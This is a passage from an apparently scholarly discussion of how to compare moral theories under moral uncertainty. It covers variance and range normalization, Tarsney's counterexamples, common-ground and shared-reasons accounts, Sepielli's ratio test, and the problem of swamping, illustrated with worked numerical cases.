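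In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney sees no obvious way to extend the rule to such theories, and thinks a broad version may be unable to avoid them. A narrow version rarely has to deal with them but has a different problem. Tarsney imagines ten options, nine of them reasonable and one terrible option that is the worst on every theory. On half of the theories, the terrible option is ten times as far below the best option as the second-worst is, and on the other half it is ten billion times as far. Variance normalization then gives the second half almost no influence over which reasonable option to choose, because the theories disagree about how bad the terrible option is, even though nobody would choose it.

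### When losing support helps an option

Tarsney also gives a case in which changing one's credences has a perverse effect. It involves two moral theories, T1 and T2, that can't be compared, and two possible states of the world, S1 and S2. T1 gives the same values in both states, but on T2 the best option depends on the state.

| | Credence before | Credence after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
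| T1 | 4/9 | 4/7 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| T2, in S1 | 2/9 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| T2, in S2 | 3/9 | 3/7 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

At first, someone certain of T2 would give S1 a probability of 2/5, so the expected values on T2 are 8, 10 and 12 for A, B and C. Narrow variance normalization stretches these values until their variance equals that of T1's values. C wins, because T2 has 5/9 of the credence. Then the person rules out the combination of T2 and S1, on which A was best. The values on T2 become 0, 10 and 20, but T2 now has only 3/7 of the credence, so losing credence in that possibility makes A win.

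The rule fails here because it treats the gap of 4 between A and C on T2, which is left over after the two states mostly cancel out, as if it were the full gap of 20. A broad method avoids this problem. If the unit for T2 stays fixed, A can win after the change only if it was already winning before.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively suggest another answer, which is to take a single expectation over both moral theories and states of the world. Moral theories would then rank outcomes, and a separate theory of rationality would deal with all uncertainty. The drawback is that this rule overrides any moral theory that includes its own view about risk, such as one that requires people to make the worst possible outcome as good as possible. They accept this because they regard such a theory as a moral theory combined with a theory of rationality.

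Tarsney argues that a single expectation isn't enough, because some theories can be compared by their content and others can't. Suppose T1 and T2 share a unit and T3 does not, and a person has credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in T1, T2 and T3. Option A is worth 1 on T1 and T2 but 0 on T3, while B is worth 0 on T1 and T2 but 1 on T3. C is worth 0 on T2 and T3, but minus a billion on T1. T1 and T2 have to be rescaled together to preserve their shared unit, and C's value on T1 makes their joint variance so large that the rescaling almost eliminates the gap between A and B on both theories. B therefore wins because of T3. If the person then drops T1, A wins, even though A was the best option on T1.

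Range normalization gives the same results here, so they are no reason to return to Lockhart's rule. The only way Tarsney sees to avoid them is to compare all theories by their content and never by statistics, but Tarsney considers this very implausible for pairs such as total and average utilitarianism.

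## The objection from content, and comparison through common ground

Statistics may be the only way to compare total with average utilitarianism, but other pairs of theories seem easy to compare by their content. Structural rules often give a different answer for those pairs, and MacAskill and colleagues use them to argue that no structural rule describes how theories really compare. A structural account allows only one comparison between any two theories, so they need only show that a person could believe in a different one without making a mistake, even if they can't prove that it is correct.

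### A hundred humans

In their main example, humans-only utilitarianism gives value only to human lives. All-sentient utilitarianism also gives value to animal lives, each worth half as much as a human life. Suppose there are only three possible worlds. The last two columns show the all-sentient theory rescaled to match the range or the variance of the humans-only theory.

| World | Humans-only | All-sentient | Equal ranges | Equal variances |
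|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 | 22 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 | 109 |

The natural view is that a human life is worth the same on both theories, which differ only over whether animals count. Both structural rules cut the value of the hundred humans on the second theory by about four-fifths. This affects decisions. With equal credence in the two theories, saving one human is worth as much as saving four animals under the natural comparison, twelve under equal ranges, and about eleven under equal variances. The distortion also grows with the number of animals. If the third world contained 8,000 of them, equal ranges would reduce the value of the hundred humans to about 2.4.

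A structuralist can deny that the natural comparison is correct, for example by explaining it away as a sceptic might. When we say that James considers extramarital sex a minor wrong and Jane considers it an abomination, perhaps we mean only that it ranks lower among all options on Jane's view, say at the 20th percentile instead of the 40th. MacAskill and colleagues answer that ranks couldn't explain why it seems sensible to hedge against a serious wrong that one thinks unlikely. This answer works against a sceptic who has only ranks, but less well against a structuralist, whose normalized theories also include the sizes of differences in value.

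Their other answer is harder to rebut. Cases like this one are much of the reason to think that theories can be compared at all, so a structuralist who dismisses them also weakens the case against scepticism.

One can also question whether the theories agree about humans. In the student essay *Moral Uncertainty, Metaethics, and Natural Law*, Katzke considers total utilitarianism and a variant that ignores Richard Nixon's welfare. Katzke argues that if general principles explain particular values, one theory values welfare and the other values something different, non-Nixonian welfare, so we can't assume that they agree even about the value of Barack Obama's welfare. Gracely had made a similar point about theories that count only existing people. But it is hard to believe that doubt about Nixon's moral standing would make everyone else's welfare incomparable between theories.

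### Changing one's mind about what matters

Meursault, another of the book's characters, begins with common-sense ethics and gradually loses his values. He decides first that art has no value, then that other people's welfare gives him no reasons, and finally that even his own happiness is neutral. It seems reasonable for him to think that less is at stake at each step. But suppose that the best option at first offers 50 units of value from art, 40 from other people's welfare and 10 from his own happiness, while the worst offers nothing. If the range between best and worst has to stay at 100, his own happiness is worth 10 at first, 20 once he gives up art, 100 once he becomes an egoist, and zero once he decides it is neutral.

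A structuralist could say that Meursault's growing despair reflects how few things he still values, not how much value he thinks there is. That may account for his mood, but it doesn't make him wrong to think that his own happiness matters exactly as much as it did before.

Abel's case involves a third theory. He is unsure whether only pleasure has value (T1), only achievement does (T2), or both do (T3), but he knows how to weigh them if both do. He also believes that a unit of pleasure is worth the same on T1 as on T3, and that a unit of achievement is worth the same on T2 as on T3.

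| Option | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: much pleasure | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B: much achievement | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| C: some of each | 50 | 100 | 150 |

Range normalization halves T2's numbers, so the achievement in B becomes worth only as much on T2 as the pleasure in A is on T1. If Abel's credences are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, B has the higher expected value on his own numbers, 80 against 65 for A. After normalization, A has the higher expected value, 60 against 40 for B. Variance normalization also ranks A above B.

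The structuralist can fairly point out that the exchange rate belongs to T3 and that neither of the other theories contains one. But Abel has a view about how each of those theories relates to T3, and it is hard to see why that view is irrational, as the structuralist has to claim.

### Amplified theories

The most general argument concerns amplified theories. One theory is an amplified version of another if it has the same ranking and the same ratios of differences, but larger differences throughout. A structural rule has to give two such theories identical numbers.

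MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who gives extra weight to the welfare of family and friends, and then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. Suppose this person originally valued a benefit to a stranger at 1 and the same benefit to a relative at 3. They might decide that relationships add no value, so that the benefit is worth 1 whoever receives it, a view called Benthamite utilitarianism. Or they might decide that they stand in a morally important relationship to every human being, so that the benefit is worth 3 whoever receives it, which is called kinship utilitarianism. The two views rank all options identically.

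The book lists five differences between them:

- On the Benthamite view there is one reason to save a life, the welfare it contains. On the kinship view there is also the relationship.
- The Benthamite view keeps the original theory's treatment of strangers, and the kinship view keeps its treatment of relatives.
- Disappointment would be a fitting response to the first change of mind, and perhaps a sense of new connection to the second.
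- The grounds for believing them differ, since someone might find it metaphysically odd that relationships could add value.
- They support different decisions under uncertainty. Suppose the person has 20% credence in one of these views and 80% in a theory on which breaking a certain promise is 10 units worse than keeping it. They should break it for a benefit of more than 40 units if the first view is Benthamite, but for anything over about 13 if it is kinship utilitarianism.

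A structuralist can reply that these are two explanations of a single theory. The difference in decisions doesn't refute this reply, because the decisions differ only if the stakes do, and whether the stakes differ is the point in dispute. A second reason for saving lives doesn't show that the total is larger, either. The link to the original theory is better evidence, because both views can be measured against that theory. Without such a link, it is much less clear what it would mean to believe in utilitarianism with everything doubled. But one reasonable pair of amplified theories is enough for the argument, and this pair seems reasonable.

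### Retreating to a fallback

The structuralist's best reply is to offer the rule only as a fallback, for people who don't already accept a comparison between the theories. Each of the cases above involves someone who does, so they don't count against this restricted rule.

The book's remaining character, Beth, shows how this would work. Like Abel, she is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but she is certain that if both do, they are absolutely incomparable. She reasonably concludes that a theory valuing only pleasure is incomparable with one valuing only achievement. A structural account of real comparisons would contradict her, because it makes any two theories with interval scales comparable, whereas a fallback rule lets her act without giving up her belief.

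On an intermediate position, a structural rule correctly describes how theories compare when they are comparable, but doesn't determine which theories are comparable. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives up the generality that made structural accounts attractive. One would need a further test to know when the rule applied, and that test would have to consider what the theories are about.

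### Finding common ground

Common-ground accounts start from content. Jacob Ross suggested in 2006 that one look for a pair of options whose difference in value we know to be the same on both theories, and use that difference as the shared unit. This leaves open how we would know. Sepielli proposed a test in 2009. For three options A, B and C, if

(CW₁(A) − CW₁(B)) ÷ (CW₁(B) − CW₁(C)) = (CW₂(A) − CW₂(B)) ÷ (CW₂(B) − CW₂(C))

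then the gap between A and B is the same size on both theories. The test considers only ratios, so *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* groups it with Lockhart's rule as a structural account, although one does have to find the same options on both theories.

Sepielli's test contradicts itself. Take utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years. Annie and Betty are both 16, and anyone we save will live nine more years. On both theories, saving both women rather than only Annie adds as much value as saving Annie rather than nobody. Since the ratio between these two differences is the same on both theories, the test implies that saving Annie adds the same amount of value on both. That amount is 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1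 for the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units.

If the women are 64 instead, the ratios still match, but the prioritarian gap is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones. (MacAskill and colleagues round the gap to 0.5 and get 18.) In general, for women aged a, the rate is √(a + 9) + √a, so it is 3 for newborns and rises with age. No single scale can satisfy all these rates, and Sepielli dropped the proposal.

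Sepielli also suggested defining the unit by a standard pair of acts, such as listening to music and killing for fun, much as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. But an egoist and a utilitarian would disagree greatly about the difference in value between those acts. Options that affect only oneself are no better as a standard, because the value of an enjoyable cup of tea is constant on total utilitarianism, but on average utilitarianism it shrinks as the population grows.

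### Shared reasons

Tarsney looks for a shared category of reasons instead of a matching ratio. Clara is certain that pleasure has value and unsure whether beauty does. She has credence p in a theory that values only pleasure and 1 − p in one that values both. Let a hedon be a unit of pleasure, and an aestheton the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the second theory. If pleasure is worth the same on both theories, the expected value of an option is

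hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

With p at 0.7, an option offering 10 hedons beats one offering 6 hedons and 10 aesthetons, by 10 to 9. With p at 0.5, the second option wins by 11 to 10. Theories with nothing in common can sometimes be compared through a third, as in Abel's case.

The shared element can also be a procedure. Tarsney imagines David, who is unsure whether Thomas is an innocent threat to ten people or a malicious one, and also unsure whether one may kill innocent threats to save others. Both of David's theories hold that an absolute prohibition applies only when one is more than 50% confident that its conditions are met. If David is 70% confident that Thomas is innocent and, independently, 60% confident that killing innocent threats is forbidden, he is 42% confident that both are true. This is below the threshold, so he may kill Thomas, and he can reach this conclusion without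 measuring how wrong killing is.

Other cases allow only a rough comparison. Simone divides her credence between utilitarianism and a view on which benefits to people below some threshold of welfare count double. Tarsney thinks whether that view raises the importance of the worse off or lowers that of the better off depends on why the threshold matters. If fairness adds to the value of welfare, benefits to the worse off matter more than they do on utilitarianism. If people who have enough have a weaker claim on others, benefits to the better off matter less.

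There may be no explanation, but it would still be plausible that the worse off count for between one and two times as much as they do on utilitarianism. If Simone's credence is evenly split, a unit of welfare for someone below the threshold is then worth between 1.33 and 1.5 units for someone above it. She can settle any choice that comes out the same at every rate in that range.

This method requires the shared value to be the same in kind and degree. Tarsney admits that this can fail. For example, someone might believe that pleasure is the only good if morality is objective, but that there are several goods if it isn't. Groups of comparable theories, which Tarsney calls comparability classes, may be "few, small, and far between". A person might then have to weigh theories within each class and use some other rule, perhaps a best guess, between classes.

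Shared categories can also conflict with one another. MacAskill and colleagues describe three theories, each valuing two goods:

| Theory | Exchange rate |
|---|---|
| T1 | 1 unit of pleasure = 1 unit of knowledge |
| T2 | 1 unit of knowledge = 1 unit of beauty |
| T3 | 1 unit of beauty = 2 units of pleasure |

If each good had the same value on every theory, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney avoids this contradiction by claiming only that a good keeps its value across theories, other things being equal. Anyone with these three rates needs a further belief about why a good is worth more on one theory than on another.

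According to the book, this begs the question, since a sceptic denies that anyone needs beliefs about how theories compare. The objection is fair if Tarsney is supposed to explain what makes comparisons true. But the article's stated aim is only to show that some comparisons have a reasonable, non-arbitrary basis, so the difficulty of comparing theories is not a reason to reject hedging altogether. Clara's case seems to be enough to show that.

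### What could make comparisons true

MacAskill and colleagues offer their own universal-scale account, modelled on Brent Mundy's theory of mass. Some philosophers think that facts about mass are at bottom relations, such as one object being heavier than another. Others, including Mundy, think that each object has an amount of mass in itself, and that the relations follow from these amounts. It makes sense to imagine a world exactly like ours but with everything twice as massive only on the second view. MacAskill and colleagues propose that options likewise have amounts of choiceworthiness in themselves, so we can compare the amount an option would have if one theory were true with the amount it would have if another were. Every amplification of a theory is then a separate theory, and comparing utilitarianism with prioritarianism means deciding how much credence each version of each deserves.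 This account explains what a comparison is but gives limited help in finding the right one, for which they rely on intuition and the usual methods of ethics. Tarsney objects that a moral theory need not be committed to such amounts. MacAskill and colleagues concede that theories that depend on the relational view may be incomparable with the rest.

Riedener's constructivism, in *Uncertain Values* (2021), does without an independent scale. On this view, comparisons between theories result from a morally uncertain person's ideal deliberation about what they ought to do given their uncertainty, and don't hold independently of such people. The deliberation follows norms for forming beliefs, such as a norm against changing one's moral views more than necessary. This requires less metaphysics than amounts of choiceworthiness. But it resembles a suggestion of Ross's that MacAskill and colleagues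 think gets the explanation backward. Suppose Kate has 80% credence in common-sense views about spending money and 20% in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor. If she ought to donate, then on Ross's suggestion the stakes must be at least four times as high on Singer's view. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we judge that she ought to donate because we already think the stakes are higher on his view. A constructivist therefore needs norms of deliberation that don't depend on prior judgments about the stakes.

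A more recent proposal avoids comparing theories. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, replaces the value a theory assigns to an option with how much the person would desire the option on the supposition that the theory is true. All the numbers then measure the strength of one person's desires. For example, suppose a lottery winner has 40% credence in a theory that assigns 1,000 to giving the money to a malaria charity and 10 to giving it to family, and 60% credence in a theory that assigns them 40 and 60. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness favors the charity by 424 to 40. But if the winner would desire giving to the charity only to degree 30 supposing the first theory were true, and the other numbers stay the same, giving to family is favored by 40 to 36. Makins presents this as an account of how to satisfy one's own preferences, and it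 seems sound for that purpose. It is less useful to someone who wants to care about each option exactly as much as it matters, because that person still needs to know how the theories compare.

### Swamping again

The rescaling that limits swamping also reduced the value of the hundred humans. Comparing theories by content restores that value but also brings back swamping, which MacAskill and colleagues accept. They compare total utilitarianism with a version that counts only people who already exist, and give existing people the same value on both theories. There were about 7 billion people, and they estimate that even a one-in-ten chance of humanity lasting as long as a typical mammal species would mean an expected 10 trillion or more future people. Suppose the only way to secure that whole future were to sacrifice everyone now alive. Using the 10 trillion figure, the sacrifice would have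 higher expected choiceworthiness for anyone with more than 0.07% credence in total utilitarianism.

The book replies that we wouldn't accept a similar argument about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, even a small credence in that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. But nobody would have concluded from this that destroying the planet must be less bad if Teller was right. If it is wrong to let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide what we do, the book argues, that is a problem for decision theory in general and gives no reason to misstate the stakes.

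This is convincing where theories share a value that fixes the unit, as these two do. The uncertainty in Teller's case was about whether the planet would be destroyed, not how bad that would be. When total utilitarianism swamps average utilitarianism, the choice of unit may be the cause. The physicists could also do calculations to show that the danger was remote, but moral philosophers have no comparable way to lower their credence in a high-stakes theory.
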